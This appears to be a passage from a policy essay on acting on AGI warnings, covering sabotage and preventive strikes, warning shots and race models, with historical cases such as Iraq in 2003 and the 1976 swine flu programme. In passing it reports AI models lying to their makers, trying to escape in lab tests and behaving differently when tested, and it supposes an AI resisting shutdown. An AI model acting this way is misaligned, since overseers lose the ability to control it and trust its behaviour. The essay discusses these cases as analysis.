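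Mueller looks at the same problem from the defender's side. A state can protect its AI projects, but an attacker will look for whatever is left exposed. An attacker that expects to stay hidden has little reason to worry about threats of retaliation, and if an attack takes few enough resources, even a minuscule chance of success may make it worth trying. Threatening to damage the attacker's own AI projects may not help much, since a state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its weaker project to cripple a stronger one. The remaining option is to make the rival less afraid, for example by sharing technology.

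Secrecy usually limits what an attacker can achieve, though. Mueller notes that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. The ministers' choice might look like this, with p, L and q as before:

| Step | Share of loss averted (r) | Expected benefit | Cost (K) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open strike | 0.30 | 54 | 60 | Wait |
| Sabotage that will stay secret | 0.15 | 27 | 20 | Act |
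| Sabotage with a 30 percent chance of exposure | 0.15 | 27 | 32 | Wait |

In the last row, exposure is assumed to add 40 to the cost, so a 30 percent chance of it adds 12 to the expected cost. Ministers who would never order an open strike might order sabotage if their intelligence service assured them that nobody would find out. They would then be relying on the service for both the warning and the promise of secrecy.

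Deniable sabotage also fits badly with MAIM's aim of deterrence. If the laboratory's staff think a failed training run was an accident, they will start it again, and their government will learn nothing about the danger of racing ahead. To deter anyone, the saboteur has to let the target know the failure was deliberate, which gives up some of the deniability that made sabotage attractive.

### Stokes's proposal

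In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report that brought this option into public debate. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report examines how the United States and China would compete if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting when it will arrive.

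The CNAS report recommends that American officials run through scenarios to work out when and how they might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, and to open diplomatic channels with Beijing about AI. The report's summary and list of recommendations do not mention military strikes.

Press accounts say the report's main text discusses military strikes and sabotage. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that conventional munitions could destroy data centres and that sabotage by cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The options he wanted Washington to study included strikes before China had AGI. He told an online event that agencies should begin working out what intelligence they would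 need to justify such steps. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), is fair if "consider" is read literally. Stokes called strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French site Developpez in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

The proposal still drew sharp reactions. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centres over what someone might later do with them would be "the height of recklessness". In Taiwan, SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」* reported that Hu Xijin, a former chief editor in China's state media, had threatened that China would answer such an attack with missiles fired at the American mainland. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, but his response gives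 some idea of the pressure it would face to retaliate.

A think-tank report is weak evidence of what any government will do, but this one does show that an experienced former official thinks the question deserves planning. His comments on retaliation also fit what this view would predict, in that sabotage looks safer than bombing. However, the same report also gives reason to doubt the fear behind the proposal. CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because that country would still need to turn AGI into wealth and power, and might fail.

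### Objections to MAIM and to striking first

Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, argue that the rules of engagement are much less clear for AI. No obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. The government in the example might decide to act when the laboratory orders more chips, when its model passes some test or when a source reports a breakthrough. If it acts on an early sign, it could attack an ordinary commercial project, but if it waits for a later one, the model may already be finished. The rival does not know which step will provoke an attack, so it cannot be sure of avoiding one.

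Poor intelligence about a rival's progress makes it harder to choose a threshold. Mueller expects outsiders to have trouble tracking progress towards AGI precisely, and CNAS concedes that nobody may be able to tell when AGI emerges. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks that this long period of guesswork is more dangerous than AGI itself. Uncertainty can restrain a cautious government, but it can also lead a frightened one into what the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro call a mistaken preventive war.

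Even a well-timed attack would probably not end the project. Critics suggest it would cause a delay of perhaps one to five years, since the target would keep its researchers and much of its knowledge and could rebuild with better protection. In the ministers' calculation, if sabotage averts only 10 percent of the loss, the expected benefit falls from 54 to 18, so they wait even if sabotage costs 25. Reiter found that preventive attacks generally failed to slow the spread of weapons, which is another reason to doubt that sabotage would avert much of the loss.

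The value of a delay depends on what the attacker can do with it. A country one year behind could use a three-year delay to take the lead. It would then have the monopoly it feared its rival would get, and the rival would have a strong reason to attack it. A country five years behind would need to attack repeatedly. A delay would help both sides if they used it to agree on limits, but they would have to start talks just after one had sabotaged the other.

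When both countries have nuclear weapons, the most serious objection is that an attack could escalate. Mueller thinks some attacks would be too small to provoke a nuclear response, but neither side can know that threshold in advance, so the attacker could misjudge it even if the sabotage went as planned. James Fearon, whose work in the 1990s helped make the commitment problem a standard explanation of war, argues that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to each other's weapons despite AGI. If he is right, the country that falls behind can still deter an invasion, so it has much less to fear from losing the race.

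Other critics doubt that anyone will gain a lead worth fighting over. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time, and think the size and duration of any temporary lead would be uncertain. This matches the version of the commitment problem in which the established power's chances fall only a little and the two states can still make a deal.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the case for MAIM as three claims that lead to two conclusions. He gives the first claim, about how much states would fear a rival's superintelligence, a probability of about 70 percent. An argument that needs several uncertain claims to be true is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each of the three claims had a 70 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all three were true would be only about 34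 percent.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a different response to the fear. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whoever is ahead. In the rule, this would reduce L, the loss a government expects if its rival succeeds, and so make a strike less tempting. But these preparations take years, so they would do little to help ministers who have just learned that a rival is four months from finishing.

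### What would show whether this view is right

The fairest test of this view would be how a government acts when it has a clear warning that a rival is about to pull far ahead, and a covert way to interfere. If it used sabotage despite the risk of exposure, that would support the view, and an open attack would support it more strongly. If governments in that position repeatedly chose export controls, spying or a faster programme of their own, the view would seem wrong, or at least true only of leaders who expect AGI to be decisive.

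In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but it was already at war with the United States, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a country at peace would bomb a rival to stop an AI project. The American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear programme had a motive closer to that, but Iran is not a major nuclear power.

Successful sabotage might never become public, so a lack of known attacks on AI projects is only weak evidence of restraint. Records of the options leaders rejected would be more useful, since they could show whether a government held back because it doubted the warning, thought an attack would fail or feared the political consequences. Only the last reason would support the view that concern for reputation, allies and legitimacy stops leaders from moving first.

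## The view that warnings will be doubted or taken as a reason to speed up

Larkfield's chief executive accepted the test result after one repeat. A more skeptical executive might ask for a third test, then a test on a working substation, and release the model on schedule while waiting for the results. A more ambitious one might believe the first result and decide that Larkfield had to build the strongest such model before anyone else did. Neither would get as far as weighing reputation, allies or legitimacy.

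On this view, most people who receive a warning doubt it, and many of those who believe it decide that they need to get the technology before others do.

### Waiting for certainty

In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, the defence researcher Regan Copple describes a meeting where American officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a military plan. Each officer offered a definition and the others disputed it. After more than 90 minutes they were no closer to agreeing and, if anything, held their own views more firmly.

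American planners have traditionally expected warning to become clearer in stages. First come broad signs that a rival is preparing for war, then visible but ambiguous military preparations, and in the last few days, supposedly, unmistakable evidence of an attack. Copple complains that many officials expect the last stage always to arrive and to leave enough time to move forces. A plan that depends on that stage may start too late or never start.

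Intelligence agencies often lack clear evidence because they have to collect the right facts and their analysts have to interpret them correctly. Even a "high confidence" assessment is an analyst's judgement. Rivals also plant false evidence, as Egypt did before it attacked Israel in 1973. And people can disagree about the same facts. Britain and the United States warned of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine three months ahead, but France and Germany refused to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious.

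The American commanders at Pearl Harbor had a war warning ten days before the attack, and naval war games had long begun with Japanese carrier aircraft bombing the base. According to Copple, the commanders still waited for information that would make it clear what to do. This is easier to criticise in hindsight, since the warning was of a move "in any direction" and naval analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack Malaya.

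Copple wants planners to prepare to act on ambiguous warnings, judging a rival by its posture and its readiness for war. They would then act on more false alarms, a drawback Copple says little about. The advice is therefore better suited to steps that are easy to reverse, such as delaying Larkfield's release by a month, than to air strikes.

With AI, the evidence may not become clearer as the danger grows. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that people once expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. When models did both in laboratory tests, most people were unconcerned. The attempts were rare and took place in contrived settings, and by the time a model makes a more competent attempt, people will be used to hearing about them.

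People can also draw opposite lessons from a near miss. In a comment quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern says that one person will think "that was close" and another will think that nothing bad happened, so the danger must be overblown. During the Cold War, each nuclear near miss gave sceptics another example of a crisis that had ended safely.

### What a disaster would have to do

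Some people expect a warning shot to persuade governments to restrain AI. A warning shot is an event, usually a harmful one, that falls short of catastrophe but shows that something worse is coming. It would have to meet several conditions to have that effect. The table shows how these conditions apply to a case close to Larkfield's, in which someone uses AI to attack critical infrastructure.

| Condition | What it requires | An AI-driven attack on infrastructure |
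|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening | Yes: hackers have cut off power before, and AI now does much of the work in some attacks |
| Timely | It comes while governments can still restrain AI | Perhaps, but nobody knows how long they have |
| Visceral | People feel its effects | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | It happens in one moment that everyone notices | Doubtful: attacks may get worse gradually |
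| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Doubtful: experts and films have predicted it for years |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI played a real part | Probably: investigators can often find traces |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Doubtful: they may want more AI for defence |
| Response available | Someone has a workable policy ready | Depends on work done beforehand |

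An attack's technical sophistication has little effect on how strongly people react to it. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down, drivers queued for petrol, and the White House got involved.

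An attack can also be clearly linked to AI and still go almost unnoticed. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used the AI models Claude and ChatGPT against nine Mexican government agencies. The attacker took data but did not cause a power cut. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* says this should have been the biggest warning shot to date, and calls it "wildly under-reported".

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, for example because the necessary hardware has spread too widely or a company has already released a catastrophically dangerous model. He warns that governments may be unable to tell when they have passed the point of no return. A government that waits for a disaster before acting could therefore find that its best options are already gone.

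Backlash may be the hardest condition to meet. After a blackout, AI companies could argue that only better AI can find and fix the weaknesses attackers exploit, and they might be right. If a hostile state was responsible, most of the anger would fall on that state. Larkfield's government could then respond to the harm the testers predicted by asking Larkfield for a stronger model.

The conditions are a useful checklist, but nobody has shown that an event must meet all of them. The discovery of the ozone hole, for instance, led to a treaty even though most people had felt no harm from it.

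### Who is ready to be persuaded

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that an event persuades only people who had already decided that such an event would show AI to be dangerous. They must also recognise it quickly when it comes, and it must point to something they can do.

She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients because it has decided that their deaths would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update. Some families suspect murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest or settled on another explanation.

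Elmore's example of a warning that worked is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She knew enough about language and computing to be shocked that a machine could hold a conversation, and within months she had left her job to campaign for a pause. One person's experience is weak evidence, but it helps her case that very few of the 100 million people who used ChatGPT in its first two months became campaigners.

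By the same argument, a shock can produce a response that has little to do with its cause. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of American officials who already wanted to topple the government of Iraq and used the September 11 attacks as their excuse. After an AI disaster, the best-prepared group might want a ban on dangerous research or a larger military AI programme.

### When shocks led to agreements

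The London think tank Chatham House (2026) is more hopeful about crises. It argues that foresight alone seldom produces lasting international rules, and that an AI crisis could briefly make possible cooperation that had seemed out of reach. It cites the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new international rules for banks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also allows that large accidents or credible near misses could make further scaling politically or legally impossible, even if companies could still afford it.

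Chernobyl is the best case for hoping that a clear warning will lead governments to act. The reactor exploded in April 1986 and spread radioactive material across Europe. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on helping countries affected by one. The harm crossed borders, and nobody could dispute its source. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and the Soviet Union was a member. Governments signed no treaty after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which did no harm abroad. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 had the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

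Action on ozone depletion took longer. Scientists proposed in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, and for a decade the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 made the problem urgent. By then the United Nations had a framework for negotiations. The manufacturer DuPont was also developing profitable substitutes, which gave the company a reason to support the limits it had once opposed. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and countries have since phased out about 98 percent of the chemicals it covers.

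COVID-19 did far more harm than either and produced a weaker agreement. Governments decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025, without the United States and with no direct means of enforcement. They were still arguing over whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory, and rich countries had put their own vaccine supplies first during the emergency.

These cases suggest that preparation matters at least as much as the size of the disaster, but they are only a few famous episodes, and it is easy to find reasons for an outcome once you know it. AI resembles COVID-19 more than Chernobyl in two respects: people could argue for years about the cause of an AI disaster, and the most important governments are rivals. AI also has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with the expertise and standing to bring those rivals together.

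### When a believed warning speeds things up

Leaders can take a danger seriously before it causes a disaster. *Warning shots*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, points out that governments understood the potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. It argues that politicians will take AI just as seriously once they realise that it threatens their own lives. But the example also supports the view that governments may treat a warning as a reason to speed up, because the first governments to understand the potential of nuclear weapons tried to build them.

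Something similar has already happened with AI. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the writings that warned of AI doom helped inspire Sam Altman to found OpenAI.

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows how speeding up in response to a warning can be rational. In its model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will build AGI first.

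- A is the value of building AGI first.
- B is the smaller value of coming second.
- c is the cost of the added danger, which both countries bear if either one speeds up.
- x is the chance that a country at the normal pace still wins against one that speeds up. It is less than one half.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The table shows one country's expected payoff for a small danger and a large one.

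| This country | Its rival | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | Normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| Speeds up | Normal pace | 70 | 50 |
| Normal pace | Speeds up | 30 | 10 |
| Speeds up | Speeds up | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, speeding up is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 70 beats 60 and 50 beats 30. Both countries therefore speed up and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by going slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever

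(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by improving its odds of coming first, which is 20 in this example.

When c is 30, the dilemma disappears. A country does best at the normal pace if its rival keeps to it too, but it should still speed up if its rival does. Both countries keeping the normal pace is stable, and so is both speeding up, so each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, a country should keep the normal pace only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

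So a warning can change the outcome in this model, but it has to reach both countries. If only one government learns that c is 30, it has to assume that its rival still thinks c is 10 and will speed up, so its own best reply is to speed up too. Sharing the warning could therefore matter more than confirming it. Abraham and colleagues also stress verification, because a country has little reason to go slowly if it cannot check that its rival is doing the same. A smaller prize for coming first or a smaller advantage from speed would also help.

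Abraham and colleagues then extend the race to many rounds, and AGI could arrive in any of them. Cooperation becomes easier if careful development yields large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose that c is 10 and each country picks one pace for the whole race. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to yield only about 1 more per round than speeding up alone would. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to yield 10 more. A warning that AGI is dangerous therefore favours restraint, but a warning that it is close can favour speeding up, and many warnings will contain both messages.

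The model simplifies by assuming that the two countries are identical and hold the same beliefs, and that AGI is certain to arrive. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that coming second could be an advantage, and that minor accidents might provoke enough public anger to slow a country that rushed. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models a similar contest in which both countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. He also finds that accumulating shared risks could create conditions for cooperation.

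### When a worse disaster deters nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result by starting with the race already under way. If one country deploys an unsafe AGI, both suffer the same catastrophe. A country deciding whether to deploy first therefore faces the same loss whether it leads or follows, so the loss does not affect its decision.

Suppose deploying AGI costs 10, the AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and the loser of the race gets nothing. A racing country will deploy once a safe AGI would be worth 20, because a 50 percent chance of gaining 20 covers the cost. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 50, a country with no rival would wait until a safe AGI was worth 70. If a warning shot convinced everyone that the loss would be 100, the country with no rival would wait until it was worth 120, but the racing country would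 still deploy at 20. Tan calls the range between the two countries' thresholds the "suicide region", because racing countries deploy there even though they expect a net loss.

The warning can even bring deployment forward if each country thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a country gives its own AGI a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent. It now deploys at a value of 10 when the catastrophe would be a loss of 50, and at any value above zero when the loss would be 100. Greater fear of the disaster makes the country more eager to be the one in charge. Tan sees this reasoning in the leaders of several AI companies, who have justified their haste by the need to stay ahead of less careful competitors.

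The two models differ mainly over whether holding back can prevent any harm. In the RAND model, too, the danger does not affect the choice of a country whose rival is already speeding up, because that country will suffer the harm either way. Tan assumes that every country is in that position. This assumption is too pessimistic if a pause by one country would lead the other to wait even a year, since both would then have more time for safety work.

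Tan concludes that a warning shot will slow the race only if it leads governments to change the payoffs. They could require a developer to deposit money that it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate, or require the winner to share its gains. The ideal deposit to cover a global catastrophe would be more than anyone could pay, but Tan argues that a smaller one would still deter some reckless deployment.

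Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She argues that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable, since it would shorten the period of guesswork that worries her. On her argument, a warning that AGI is close would be a reason to hurry.

### Wanting the technology and fearing the blame

Neither model includes reputation, allies or legitimacy, and the countries race anyway. If voters, courts and every allied government promised not to blame a country for holding back, a country that had been afraid of blame could stop racing. But a country in the RAND example with a danger of 10 would still speed up, because it would prefer 70 to 60.

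The two motives can look the same from outside. If Larkfield releases its model despite the test result, its chief executive may have feared looking timid to investors, or may have wanted to stay ahead of other labs. A government order to withhold the model would help tell these motives apart. An executive who feared looking timid could obey with some relief, since nobody could call it timid to follow the order. One who feared falling behind would object unless the order also covered Larkfield's competitors. One who wanted the capability for its own sake would resist even if it did, or would withhold the model from customers and keep building stronger ones in private.

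## The view that waiting is often the right decision

Larkfield's government could order the company to withhold its model and turn out to be wrong. The testers may have used a simplified copy of a power network, without the alarms and manual switches that engineers rely on in a real one. The intelligence agency has misjudged the foreign laboratory before and may be doing so again. Acting on a mistaken warning could ruin a company or kill people in a building that posed no threat.

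On this view, it is good that acting first puts an actor's reputation, alliances and legitimacy at risk, because the actor then has a reason to show its evidence to people who do not share its fears before it does something irreversible. For example, a minister who needs an ally's help has to explain why the agency expects the laboratory to finish in four months rather than four years, and the ally's analysts may spot a weak step in the reasoning.

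These consequences improve decisions only if they fall mainly on actors who turn out to be wrong. If allies resent a well-founded sanction as much as a baseless one, their resentment will discourage both equally.

### Attacks on rivals that have built nothing

In their 2014 paper *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro showed that a government can reason correctly and still attack a rival that has built nothing. In their model, the rival chooses whether to invest in new weapons, whereas in the commitment problem it will grow stronger whatever happens. The other side may not be able to see what the rival chose.

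If the investment is easy to see, peace holds. The rival knows that building would bring an attack, so it doesn't build, and the established power has no reason to attack. Secrecy changes this, as a simplified version with invented numbers shows:

- A secret programme costs the rival 5 and brings it 40 if it finishes.
- An attack costs the rival 60, whether or not it was building anything.
- A finished programme would cost the established power 50. Attacking costs it 20 and always stops the programme.
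- The established power's spies have a 20 percent chance of finding a programme that exists, and they never report one that doesn't.

The reasoning then runs as follows.

1. Suppose the established power attacks only when its spies find something. The rival expects 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 60 − 5 = 15 from building, so it builds.
2. The established power can work this out, so it isn't reassured when its spies find nothing. Attacking makes sense if the chance of a hidden programme is above 20 ÷ 50, or 40 percent.
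3. But it can't sensibly attack every time. A rival that expected this would never build, and the attacks would be pointless.
4. The only stable outcome is a mixture. The rival builds about 45 percent of the time, and the established power attacks in three-quarters of the cases where its spies find nothing. Of those attacks, 60 percent hit a rival that had built nothing.

The results change with the cost of attacking:

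| Cost of attacking | How often the rival builds | Attacks without evidence that hit a rival with no programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 80% |
| 20 | 45% | 60% |
| 30 | 65% | 40% |

Debs and Monteiro reach a similar general conclusion, that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming. This supports the case for political penalties for attacking, since a government that faces larger ones makes fewer mistaken attacks. However, its rivals also arm more often because they have less to fear.

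Better information avoids that trade-off. If the spies could find half of all secret programmes, the rival would expect to lose 15 by building and would never try. A foreign AI project, however, is much closer to the hidden case, since outsiders can see a data centre but not what its owners are training there.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro's example is the American-led invasion of Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government once had chemical weapons and a secret nuclear programme, and it had repeatedly obstructed inspectors, so few people took a lack of evidence as a sign that it had disarmed. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

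The United States could have waited for United Nations inspectors to finish their work before invading Iraq. The inspectors had returned in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that the remaining work would take months rather than years. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In a 2011 review of two books on American foreign policy, Sarah Kreps cited Congressional Research Service figures showing that only the Second World War had cost the United States more than the war in Iraq.

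Scholars disagree about how the mistake happened. Chaim Kaufmann argues that officials had already settled on a policy and picked the intelligence that would help them sell it. Robert Jervis thinks almost everyone honestly misread scattered evidence because of Saddam's record. If Jervis is right, a government can consult widely and still be wrong, because everyone it asks has made the same mistake. In that case, only new evidence would have helped, and the inspectors were collecting it.

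Iraq also fits poorly with the claim that political consequences force leaders to prove their case. Kreps points out that the American public supported the war even before the administration began arguing for it. Several allies objected, but the United States went ahead anyway.

### The swine flu vaccination programme of 1976

In February 1976, tests showed that a new influenza virus, similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, had spread among more than 200 recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. David Sencer, the director of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), recommended making enough vaccine for the whole population, and President Gerald Ford agreed. The programme vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn, but the pandemic never came (Sencer and Millar, 2006, *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*).

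The vaccine caused some people to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. Investigators then found 1,098 cases across the country, including 532 in people who had recently had the vaccine, according to *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979). They estimated that the vaccine had caused just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, which would be roughly 400 cases in all. More than 30 people with the syndrome died, according to History News Network's *Fear of a Swine Flu Epidemic in 1976 Offers Some Lessons*.

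At the end of January 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, and his team decided to replace Sencer. They told him on 4 February, and the news leaked three days later while he and Califano were at a televised meeting about flu vaccine. Many health officials saw the dismissal as a public punishment. Sencer had already led the CDC for more than ten years, so swine flu was probably not the only reason, but other officials could easily conclude that acting on a warning is bad for a career.

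Sencer and his colleague Donald Millar, who ran the programme, still defended it thirty years later. They argued that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and that the $137 million budget was tiny compared with the potential cost of a pandemic. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is reasonable, since a precaution can be right on the evidence of the time and still prove unnecessary.

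The timing is harder to defend. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *Reflections*, a chapter of their study of the programme, argue that Sencer treated making the vaccine and injecting people as a single decision, when only making it had a deadline. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, which would have stopped production for months. The government could have stored the vaccine and begun injections only after a second outbreak of a stated size. One of Sencer's expert advisers had recommended stockpiling at the time.

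Sencer and Millar reply that officials feared the virus would spread faster than anyone could organise mass vaccination. Some of the programme's critics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have organised it within two months of a new outbreak. No pandemic followed, so it remains unclear how dangerous stockpiling the vaccine would have been, but it would have spared the people the vaccine harmed.

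### What the law requires

International law puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to strike first. The traditional standard comes from the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. As quoted in The Statesman, the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Striking first is therefore justified only if an attack is imminent and nothing milder would stop it.

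Lawyers disagree about how much this allows. Middle East Eye's *Are US-Israeli strikes on Iran legal under international law* sets out three readings of self-defence described by international lawyer Marko Milanovic. The strictest allows a state to respond only after an attack. The middle reading also allows it to act when an attack is imminent, which can include when it has its last chance to stop an enemy that has both the intent and the capability to attack. The loosest would allow a state to prevent threats that are still developing, which Milanovic considers unlawful under the United Nations Charter.

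An attack on the laboratory in the example would not meet even the less strict version of the middle reading, because the ministers have no evidence of intent.

The strategist Colin Gray takes the opposite view in *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007). He argues that prevention is "legal enough" as self-defence, and that a state facing weapons of mass destruction may find it too late to strike if it waits for hostile behaviour to confirm its suspicions. He thinks many people who ask for more time for diplomacy are simply trying to delay military action. He accepts that his reading of the law leaves it with no real power to restrain states. Yet even Gray would support a preventive attack only very occasionally, when he expected other methods to fail, the attack to succeed, and its benefits to far outweigh its drawbacks.

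Governments do not always suffer much for breaking these rules. The International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* reports that after the American strikes on Iran in 2025, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that they had no legal framework but that there was "a legitimacy" in neutralising Iran's nuclear sites. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, the law made the American government give a reason, and it sent the Security Council a letter claiming self-defence. Brian Finucane (2026), a former State Department lawyer, argues in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the letter failed to identify a legal basis for the attack.

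### If a rival gets AGI first

Some of the pressure to act early comes from the belief that the loser of the race to AGI will be at the winner's mercy. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that this is unlikely if the losing country has nuclear weapons, because a state that can destroy an invader's cities is extremely dangerous to invade, however strong the invader is. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure.

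To overcome this, a country with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or block almost all retaliation. Fearon doubts it could do either. The attack would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. The rival could also use decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Missile defence has a similar weakness, because a rival that feared its missiles would be stopped could find other ways to deliver its weapons.

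Fearon concludes that the chance of a decisive military advantage is too small to justify preemptive attacks or a frantic arms race.

Fearon's argument is a good reason for patience with a rival government, but not with every danger from AI. It gives little comfort to countries without nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed allies, and he accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory that its opponent cares less about. He also worries that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons, and these people are much harder to deter than governments. He writes that he has no "considered views" on AI systems that threaten people on their own initiative.

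### When there may be no second chance

Waiting makes sense only if somebody can still act later. The decision rule for acting first can include this. As before, p is the chance that the danger is real and K is the cost of acting. Let B be the benefit of acting now if the danger is real, and s the share of that benefit that would still be available after a delay. If the delay will reveal whether the danger is real, waiting is better when

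(1 − p) × K > p × B × (1 − s)

The left side is what waiting saves if the warning is a false alarm, and the right side is what it loses if the danger is real. If p is 0.5, K is 25 and B is 60, waiting is better when s is above about 0.58. While Larkfield's model is unreleased, the government can repeat the test and lose almost nothing. If Larkfield published the model's files for anyone to download, nobody could recall the copies, and s would fall close to zero. Waiting also saves nothing if another month of tests would leave everyone as unsure as before.

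People may get no second chance with some AI dangers, such as a system that escapes its operators' control and can resist every attempt to shut it down. The only conclusive proof of such a danger might be the catastrophe itself, in which case a government that insisted on proof would act too late.

This is a serious objection, but people can use it to justify almost anything. In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, then the American national security adviser, said of Iraq that "we don't want the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud". Fearon similarly argues that if people may imagine AGI having any capability that physics allows, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Anyone who says there will be no second chance should therefore have to show that the danger is reasonably likely.

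The objection also supports delaying Larkfield's release by a month much more strongly than it supports bombing the foreign laboratory, because nobody could reverse the bombing if the warning proved false.

Officials can judge when time is running out by working backwards from the last moment a step would still succeed. Larkfield plans to release its model in six weeks. If the government's own tests take three weeks and a legal order then takes two, the tests have to start within a week. The foreign laboratory may finish in four months, which is probably too little time to negotiate an inspection agreement but enough to prepare an air strike. Waiting can therefore leave a government with only violent options.

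Other signs would also show that the time to act is closing:

- thieves have tried to copy the model's files
- a second company has reproduced the dangerous ability
- customers are building the model into systems that they cannot quickly switch off
- the model has begun to recognise tests and behave differently in them, so further testing reveals less.

Officials should decide in advance which of these would make them act and which findings would make them stand down. In July 1976, after months without a new case of swine flu, Ford asked whether anything had changed. His health officials told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Nobody had said beforehand how many quiet months would be enough to change the plan, so Ford went ahead with it.

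## What past leaders did when warned of an attack or a rival's weapon

Nobody could tell President Ford how likely a swine flu pandemic was, but Golda Meir, the prime minister of Israel, had far better evidence of an attack on the morning of 6 October 1973. A highly placed Egyptian source had reported a 99 percent chance that Egypt and Syria would attack that evening. The head of her army wanted to strike first, but she refused.

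Decisions like hers don't appear in Reiter's and Lindley's counts of wars. Studying such decisions requires records of what leaders believed and why they acted or waited. Enough is known about six episodes since 1961 to reconstruct most of this, although many of the documents on the most recent, the attacks on Iran, are still secret.

### Israel in May and June 1967

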